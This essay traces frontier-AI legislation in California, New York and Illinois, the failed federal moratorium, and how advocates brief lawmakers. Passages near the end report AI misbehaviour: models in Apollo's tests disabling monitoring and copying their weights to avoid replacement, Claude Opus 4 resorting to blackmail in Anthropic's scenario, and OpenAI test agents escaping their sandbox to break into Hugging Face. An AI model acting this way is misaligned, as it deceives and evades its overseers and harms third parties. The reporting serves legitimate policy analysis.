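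The bill's supporters had less money than its opponents, but some of them came from the AI industry itself. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose own AI company it would have regulated. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, contrasted Anthropic's response with OpenAI's, which they called fearmongering.

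In the last week, more than 125 actors, directors and musicians, many of them Californian Democrats, wrote to Newsom and reminded him that "we voted for you" (*Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). They had no expertise in AI safety, but they could show a politician with national ambitions that the bill had support among his donors and voters. Newsom admitted that on a bill like this the decision could depend on "who the last person on the call was".

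### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he accepted that California should act before a catastrophe happened (Newsom, 2024). His main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or handled sensitive data, and said that any rules should rest on empirical evidence about what AI could do.

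These reasons are in tension. If small models are also dangerous, the remedy is a broader law, but Newsom also worried in his message about holding back innovation. The case for a threshold based on computation is stronger than he allowed, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it intends to use before training a model, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities.

Newsom had also signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto, including rules on election deepfakes and digital copies of actors. In his veto message, he distinguished those "specific, known risks" from the threats in SB 1047. This again fits Keck and Sikkink's pattern, since he rejected a bill about harm that had not yet happened after signing bills about harms people had already suffered.

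### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state design a better approach. Three of them led the group that wrote the report: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June.

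The report argued that governments knew too little about what developers were doing. Without endorsing any bill, it recommended that companies publish their safety practices, that outsiders check them, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, originally only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate approved that version 37 to 0. Wiener added the duties on publication and incident reporting in July 2025, a few weeks after the final report. The timing is good evidence that the report shaped the bill. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) includes an endorsement of the result from the people who wrote the report. The report also made the bill easier for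 Newsom to sign, because he could present it as the product of an inquiry he had ordered instead of as a retreat from the veto.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
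| Safety testing | Test for critical harms before release and take reasonable care to prevent them | Publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No equivalent |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down all copies the developer controls | No equivalent |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the plan must describe any use of outside assessors |
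| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to manage safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% for repeat violations, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

For a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum. But the state could have imposed that penalty only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, it can also fine a company that fails to publish its plan, violates the plan or misleads the public about it.

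SB 53 mainly makes large developers' safety plans binding. These companies had already published plans voluntarily, but a company that abandoned its plan risked only bad press. Now it must follow the plan or change it openly and explain why. The law's weakness is that the company still writes the plan. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Musk's xAI complies with a minimal document that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

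The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), though the weaker law, is more explicit about alignment, a subject that a Senate hearing two years earlier had barely touched. It lists "loss of control" among the dangers that prompted it, and counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a source of catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to report regularly to the state on risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

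SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than these definitions suggest. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. An escape that injures nobody, like the one by OpenAI's agent in July 2026, might therefore go unreported. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

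### The moratorium

While Wiener was rewriting the bill, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models and automated decisions, with some exceptions. Supporters said that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Opponents replied that Congress was offering no federal rules in exchange.

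The Senate was handling the bill under a procedure that requires only a simple majority but limits the bill to budget matters. Ted Cruz, who led the effort there, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so a state could lose funds if it enforced its AI laws.

The moratorium's opponents had little in common apart from state laws they wanted to keep. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, as did 260 state legislators from all fifty states. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to remove the moratorium. Common Sense Media and other child safety groups also opposed it, along with parents who blamed chatbots for harm to their children. Musicians and actors wanted to protect laws against copying their voices. AI safety groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped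 to organise the opposition, and Steve Bannon attacked the moratorium from the right.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the senator who mattered most. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop people using AI to imitate singers without permission, and the Nashville music industry didn't want to lose it. Blackburn had also worked for years on children's safety online. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the pause to five years and exempted laws on children and on people's likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child safety advocates and Democrats pointed out that companies could use this phrase to challenge almost any exempted law. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, saying that the wording didn't protect the people who most needed protection.

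Other Republicans had different reasons for opposing the moratorium. Josh Hawley had opposed it from the start because he wanted states to be able to restrain technology companies. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, like the governors, disliked overriding the states. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, objected that the moratorium threatened consumer protection laws and broadband funds, and joined Blackburn in proposing to remove it.

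Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had evidently lost. Blackburn's stated reasons were protecting children and musicians, and there is little sign that worries about losing control of AI changed any senator's vote, so the result was not a vote for regulating frontier AI. The AI safety groups saved SB 53 from the moratorium by joining people who were defending laws on other subjects.

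### The executive order and New York's bill

In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and House leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December after Republicans as well as Democrats objected. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December.

Because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and agencies to consider withholding some grants from states that had them. It also called on White House advisers to draft legislation that would override state AI laws. A draft of the order leaked in November had dismissed the fears behind SB 53 as speculative, but the only state law the final version criticised by name was a Colorado law on algorithmic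 discrimination.

The order barred the advisers from proposing to override state laws on child safety. This was both a concession to the coalition that had defeated the moratorium and a way to divide that coalition. If Congress exempts the laws parents care about, defenders of frontier AI laws lose some of their most persuasive allies.

New York was deciding on its own bill at the time. The legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. In some ways it was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

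Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it. Hochul first proposed replacing most of the text with California's. She signed the bill in late December, days after Trump's order, on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, applies the main duties to companies earning more than $500 million a year, and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect in January 2027.

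New York kept a few stricter rules. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed regulations, a power that California didn't give to any agency.

### Illinois brings back the audit

*California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) suggested that other states might use SB 53 as a template if Congress didn't stop them. Illinois did so on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow California's and New York's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

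The main addition is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that was in SB 1047 but was dropped from SB 53. The act is already law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The Illinois bill faced little opposition. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee the company still preferred federal rules but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a de facto national standard. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would be making highly subjective judgments without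 national standards.

By then, the sponsors could also cite events instead of only forecasts. Representative Daniel Didech mentioned an attack that used AI against a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release publicly. In 2024, Wiener could say only that people were attempting such things.

Bullock agrees with TechNet that the standards are vague, but worries that the audits will be too lenient. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so a strict auditor may lose business, and Illinois has no explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, pointed out that auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety plan, so a company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

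### Did advocates win by asking for less?

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, and Wiener wrote both. The simplest explanation for the different result is that they asked for less the second time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the second bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists more than a dozen cuts made during 2025 to satisfy opponents. These changes removed a planned audit requirement, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Over the same period, possibly in response, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet moved from outright opposition to requesting further amendments, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

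Newsom signed SB 53 although it didn't meet the objections in his veto message. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, added a revenue test that left out still more small developers, and didn't distinguish between risky and ordinary uses. The largest change was in what the law demanded of companies, which suggests that cost to the industry had mattered more in 2024 than the choice of threshold.

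SB 1047 may deserve more credit, even though it failed. The governor commissioned the expert report because he had vetoed the bill and promised an alternative, and SB 53 reused its whistleblower protections and computing cluster. This is firmer evidence of the bill's influence than a sponsor's claim, in a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener after the veto, that it had "inspired a national movement". Companies that had spent a year fighting liability and shutdown duties could also see that they might face them again if they blocked a transparency law. In the facial recognition campaign, the threat of city bans similarly made manufacturers more willing to accept rules.

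New York and Illinois help to distinguish the two readings. Hochul narrowed the RAISE Act before signing it, which again suggests that a governor will accept publication and reporting duties but not a ban on releasing risky models. Illinois passed its law without an earlier bill being vetoed there, so a state evidently doesn't need to fight over a stronger bill first. But Illinois could copy California's law, which might not have existed without SB 1047.

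Other developments made transparency requirements easier to accept by 2025. The leading companies had published safety plans, partly because of promises they made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the EU's AI Act already required similar work from them. A modest disclosure bill might have passed in California in 2024 if anyone had proposed it in place of SB 1047, since even the California Chamber of Commerce agreed, while asking for the veto, that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety were critical.

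Governors signed the later bills more because they demanded less than because SB 1047 had failed, though that failure probably explains why Newsom had an expert report and a promise to fulfil within a year. Illinois restored the audit requirement once the basic law was familiar, so the states that followed California have not simply accepted weaker laws. But none of the three states has adopted SB 1047's central rule, that a company must not release a model it cannot make reasonably safe. A bipartisan 2026 draft bill in Congress copies some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word, but it would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

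## What experiments and briefings show about persuading lawmakers

The history of a law seldom shows which argument persuaded the legislators who voted for it. Researchers can compare arguments by randomly assigning which one each legislator receives. Few have done this with AI, and the main experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out.

### An email to every state legislator

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of more than 7,300 American state legislators, nearly all of them. The emails offered information about AI and a place at a webinar that December. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, their paper on the results, compares three approaches: a story, expert information with fact sheets, and, as a control, a plain description of the think tank. Each approach had two versions,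 one framed around technological competition and the other around ethics.

One story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, and another was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The researchers counted clicks on the story or fact sheet, clicks to register for the webinar, and attendance. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a gap too small to show that stories work better. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one. Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that this held regardless of party. On social media, by contrast, only economic discussion of AI had preceded attention in Congress.

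Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded much more. So did legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI, presumably because they had more to learn. Advocates face an awkward choice, since the legislatures that most need information often have no staff free to read it.

The percentages are relative, so if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to a story. Some of the increase may have come from the links, because the control email linked only to the think tank's website, which is less tempting than a story or a fact sheet. This doesn't affect the comparison between stories and expert information, which is the more useful result.

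A click shows that somebody in the office, quite possibly an aide, thought the subject deserved a brief look. It doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and it is a weaker sign of interest than a mention in debate. The experiment therefore measured who pays attention, although Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as "persuasive". It also provides little direct evidence about interest in alignment, because a wrongful arrest and a trade rivalry are much easier to picture than a model with the wrong goals.

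Another political scientist, Adam Zelizer, came closer to measuring persuasion. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators on real bills while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator. Legislators' positions on the bills they were not briefed on showed what they would have done anyway. The interview's title gives the optimistic conclusion. A group that briefs lawmakers on AI could easily copy the design by drawing lots to decide which subjects each legislator hears about.

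### What officials think before anyone briefs them

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed just over 500 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and just over 500 a year later. Of these officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt well enough informed. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% of British MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.

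The share of local officials who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two American surveys. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. The share of officials who expected AI to do harm over the rest of the century also rose, from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT came out between the surveys. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but using ChatGPT, or reading about it every day, probably changed these officials' views more than any advocate's choice of words did.

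Democratic and Republican legislators agree more on whether AI needs regulating than on how to do it. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff sent state legislators a questionnaire after the email experiment. Of those who replied, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to something softer, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans also ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to, while both parties ranked academics second on ethical questions. Only 129 legislators replied, about 2% of those asked, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. They replied in 2021 and 2022, before the parties had begun to take sides on AI.

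The same researchers studied the debates on four state laws to see what set off partisan fights. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsored a bill to regulate software that advises judges on releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first cited racial bias and met resistance. They then argued that nobody could see inside the "black box", dropped the requirement to prove the software free of bias, and won a unanimous vote. In Colorado two years later, a bill on discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote, with industry on one side, civil rights groups on the other, and no academic witnesses. The next year, six academics supported a Colorado bill on facial recognition, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for it.

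Four successful bills are too few to establish a rule, and Idaho's bill lost its strongest provision to win unanimous support. Still, the pattern is encouraging for anyone explaining alignment, because the difficulty of seeing why a model behaves as it does is a new issue that neither party had claimed. Jacobson and colleagues think this advantage is temporary and has already shrunk as lobbying has become better organised.

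### Testing messages on the public

Most of the recent message tests have used members of the public rather than legislators, although public concern does matter to legislators. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested AI risk themes on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.

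Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more readily with information about their own lives. They also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after reports of suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a crude measure, since someone can worry about AI without searching for that phrase.

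In a larger trial in March 2026, the campaigning research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, environmental harms scored 100 on the group's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14. The index compares the harms with one another, so the scores aren't percentages of readers willing to act. More than a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

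Extinction ranked last in both studies, but jobs ranked at the top in the first and in the middle in the second. Surveys of concern about losing control of AI also conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues report that it has held steady at about 60%, citing research by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. The forum post cites the same foundation for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Different survey questions may explain the gap, but the numbers are too inconsistent to support a claim that warnings about extinction are losing public support.

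A July 2026 test suggests why such warnings fail to persuade. The research firm Engagious had separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women turn a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. They heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

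In August the firm replaced the executives in its script with an account of how OpenAI's test agent had escaped that July and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure. The firm had also changed the script to admit that the risk sounded like Hollywood, and to say that AI was dehumanising people instead of making them dumber. The new groups may also have differed from the old ones. The incident probably helped, but focus groups can't show by how much.

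More important for lobbying, people in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than "more regulation" in general, which fits the answers Republican legislators had given about formal rules.

### Briefing British parliamentarians

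The most detailed account of explaining alignment risk to legislators comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third were from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords, and a third from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

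García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the politicians ControlAI met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as drafting speeches. One aide said it was good only for chicken recipes. MPs have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so they rarely have anyone free to research AI. Many of the politicians were glad to ask basic questions in private. ControlAI got most of its meetings by writing to people with no known interest in AI and following up until they answered.

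The 45-minute briefing began with expert opinion. García Martínez quoted the 2023 extinction statement, handed over the list of signatories, and waited while the politician read the names. An adviser who simply asserts that AI could cause extinction has to prove it on the spot, and few people will take a lobbyist's word for it. When some politicians objected that chief executives exaggerate the power of AI in order to attract investors, García Martínez replied that independent scientists had also signed and that employees had given up valuable shares to speak out. Starting with the experts worked with British politicians, but a similar appeal to authority failed with American conservatives, perhaps because the American script relied entirely on executives.

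The adviser then explained the danger with the phrase "grown, not built". Bourgon had made the same point about uninterpretable models to the Senate in 2023. The phrase is a fair summary, though it understates how much developers control the data and the rewards. It is also short enough for a politician to repeat to a constituent. García Martínez considers this essential because politicians are reluctant to back a campaign they can't explain in their own words.

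ControlAI next compared AI with other dangerous industries. Makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before anyone uses them, and it argued that AI developers should have to do the same. The comparison makes the demand sound ordinary, but it is weaker than it looks. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, and regulators know how to run a drug trial, but there is no agreed test for whether a very capable model is safe. A sceptic could object that Parliament would be imposing a standard no one knows how to meet, though ControlAI would presumably answer that this is a good reason not to build such models.

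Every briefing ended with one clear request, to support a public statement, and one in three lawmakers agreed. García Martínez treats agreement as the best sign of real interest, because British politicians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

### The later figures

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) reports that by 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster, from more than 160 meetings. Two members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded wrote the assessment, and they disclose the conflict of interest. They calculate that 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The rise from one in three may be due to practice, a more familiar subject or a different way of counting. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*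 (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number of signatories at "more than 125".

Two debates in the House of Lords followed, and in March 2026 a supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. On the scale of five outcomes, the campaign had reached the first, and the amendment had not yet reached the third.

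The Canadian effort has been just as quick, with one employee meeting 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Several of the witnesses came from ControlAI and its allies. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 "members of Congress and staff". According to lgonza, only 18 were members, and the rest of the contact was with aides in more than 90 offices. ControlAI also makes a bolder request there, for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

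These figures don't show how much the briefings changed anyone's mind. Politicians who agree to a 45-minute meeting with a stranger about AI risk are more open to the warning than those who ignore the email, so a rate of one in two among them is weak evidence about the rest. There was no comparison group of politicians who were willing to meet but had to wait. Some of those briefed might have signed anyway after reading the news, and a few other politicians did sign without a meeting.

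The statement is also milder than its reputation. Its first sentence reports that experts and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory believes. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. A member can agree to all this without opposing the party whip or giving up anything. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in British AI as well as recognition of the threat. ControlAI wants nobody to build superintelligence, which is compatible with Berger's aims but might lead to different votes.

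People had told García Martínez at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording, but some did. lgonza compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others and found few that had recruited parliamentarians as fast. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, with well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press. The most important comparison is with the Big Ask, a climate campaign that collected 412 MPs' signatures and got the Climate Change Act in three and a half years, with some 200,000 people writing to their MPs. ControlAI has shown that a small team can win signatures without that kind of public pressure, but it hasn't yet won a law.

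Other groups demonstrate AI risks to lawmakers instead of describing them. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* profiles CivAI, a nonprofit started after ChatGPT appeared, whose founders have presented to state lawmakers and federal officials. A demonstration directly addresses the chicken-recipe problem, but it works better for misuse, which anyone can stage in a committee room, than for loss of control.

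### From a laboratory test to a briefing

On loss of control, García Martínez recommends showing lawmakers *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a December 2024 study by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. "Scheming" means pursuing a goal while hiding this from the people in charge.

The researchers gave six models a goal, told them to achieve it at all costs, and put them in invented situations where deception would help. In one, a model whose goal was to promote renewable energy found a memo saying that its developers would replace it with a model that put profit first. It also found that it could access the server meant for its replacement. Some models copied what they took to be their own weights to that server, but the files were dummies.

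Five of the six models schemed in at least one type of test. OpenAI's o1 tried to switch off its monitoring in only about 5% of runs of one test, and to copy itself in about 2% of runs of another, but once it had schemed, it stayed deceptive in over 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. The researchers concluded that models were capable of scheming but did not estimate how often they scheme in ordinary use.

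Newspapers then reported that ChatGPT had tried to save itself from being shut down. This roughly describes a few runs, but it omits that the model had been ordered to pursue a goal at all costs, that the company was fictional, and that the behaviour occurred at low rates. Readers who don't know about the order will naturally assume that the model wanted to survive. García Martínez took an article from *The Times* about this into meetings and found that politicians usually asked to keep the press cuttings. An aide who looks at one a month later will see the headline without the explanation that accompanied it.

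By early 2026 the idea had reached parliamentary business, though the study was only one of many possible sources. Sobel's amendment, as Andrea quotes it, describes superintelligent AI as able to "escape human oversight". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question that February about the government's preparations for loss of control. The minister replied that many experts took the possibility seriously. A politician who knew only the headline might think that ChatGPT had already escaped human oversight.

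A version for a busy legislator could keep the conditions and still be plain:

Researchers told six AI models to pursue a goal at all costs and put them in made-up situations where deceiving people would help. Five of the six deceived people at least once, though in many cases rarely. The tests show that AI systems can deceive the people in charge of them, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

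This wording is less exciting than the headline, but an opponent who has read the paper can't discredit it. García Martínez also warns that many people assume a machine must be conscious or evil to scheme. The word "told" in the first sentence helps counter that assumption by showing that the goal came from a person.

Advocates need to take even more care when they cite a high percentage. *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model learned from a fictional company's emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, but the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. A lawmaker who hears "96%" without the scenario will take it for the chance that an AI assistant in an ordinary office resorts to blackmail.

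### Should advocates lead with extinction?

ControlAI argues that advocates should tell lawmakers about the risk of extinction at once and "without mincing words". Its critics mostly accept that the risk is real but think it is a bad place to start. The forum post that reports the Social Change Lab trial argues for opening with concrete harms that people can fight locally. It contrasts the roughly 300 people at a protest by the campaign group PauseAI in London in February 2026 with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is a little unfair, since signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest.

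Much of the disagreement disappears once lawmakers and the public are considered separately. Even that post praises ControlAI's results with parliamentarians and objects only to using extinction to rouse the public. A politician in a private meeting has time to hear the whole argument and a professional duty to think about unlikely disasters, while a voter scrolling past an advertisement has neither. Some politicians already think about such disasters unprompted. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, introduced one witness on AI by recalling Stephen Hawking's fear that machines would supersede people.

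Members of the public may doubt the danger from AI, or accept it but give it low priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* notes that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement in an earlier poll. Of those who disagreed, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, while many cited other threats as more urgent.

People who favor starting with nearer harms also argue that discussing them leads naturally to the larger one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* connects common worries about lost jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance with the fear that people will gradually lose control. The script that Engagious found most effective moved from present problems to the Hugging Face incident and then to catastrophe. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms,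 so an advocate can probably raise both extinction and immediate harms.

Appealing to legislators' existing concerns can lead to the wrong remedy. A legislator worried about electricity bills will want fewer data centres nearby, and one worried about children will want age checks on chatbots. Neither would stop a company from training a model that it can't control. ControlAI refuses to support a moratorium on data centres for this reason. A politician who later learns that a visitor who talked about jobs was really worried about extinction may also wonder what else the visitor left out. Funders of AI safety work in Washington have already faced accusations of hidden motives.

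How much an advocate needs to say about extinction depends mostly on what they are asking for. The people in the first Engagious test wanted incident reports and government testing whether or not they believed in a catastrophe, so an advocate for those measures can start with whatever the legislator already cares about and mention extinction without having to convince them of the risk. A ban on superintelligence makes little sense to anyone who doesn't take that risk seriously, so advocates for a ban have to explain the risk in the first meeting.

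## Incidents, warnings from inside the labs and bills in Congress, 2026

The open letters of 2023 warned of a loss of control that nobody had yet seen. In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems, which gave campaigners a real event to talk about. By the end of September, members of Congress had put forward several new bills on frontier AI, and a Senate subcommittee was investigating OpenAI. The dates on the drafts suggest that the incident caused only part of this activity.

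### Attention before July

Congress was already worried about frontier AI in the spring. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

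Nine days later a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, with company executives and academics. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes members raising topics from sexual deepfakes to AI's energy use. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank where Omaar worked, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". Extinction had barely come up at Altman's Senate hearing in 2023, but now a Republican member had raised it himself.

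Several proposals, part of what Kingdon calls the policy stream, were also ready or nearly ready before anything went wrong. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill in 2025 that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. By 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad bill with a part on frontier models. In late June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models.

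### The Hugging Face incident

In one of its tests of how well its models can hack, OpenAI reduced the models' usual refusals and put them in an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and called the episode an unprecedented cyber incident.

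Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew whose AI agent was responsible. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with the models the public uses. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. A week later it added that they had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

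News reports said the models had gone rogue. OpenAI's account is less dramatic but closer to what alignment researchers worry about, since the models pursued their assigned goal by means nobody intended. Although OpenAI had told the models to hack and had loosened their restrictions, it had not told them to hack Hugging Face.

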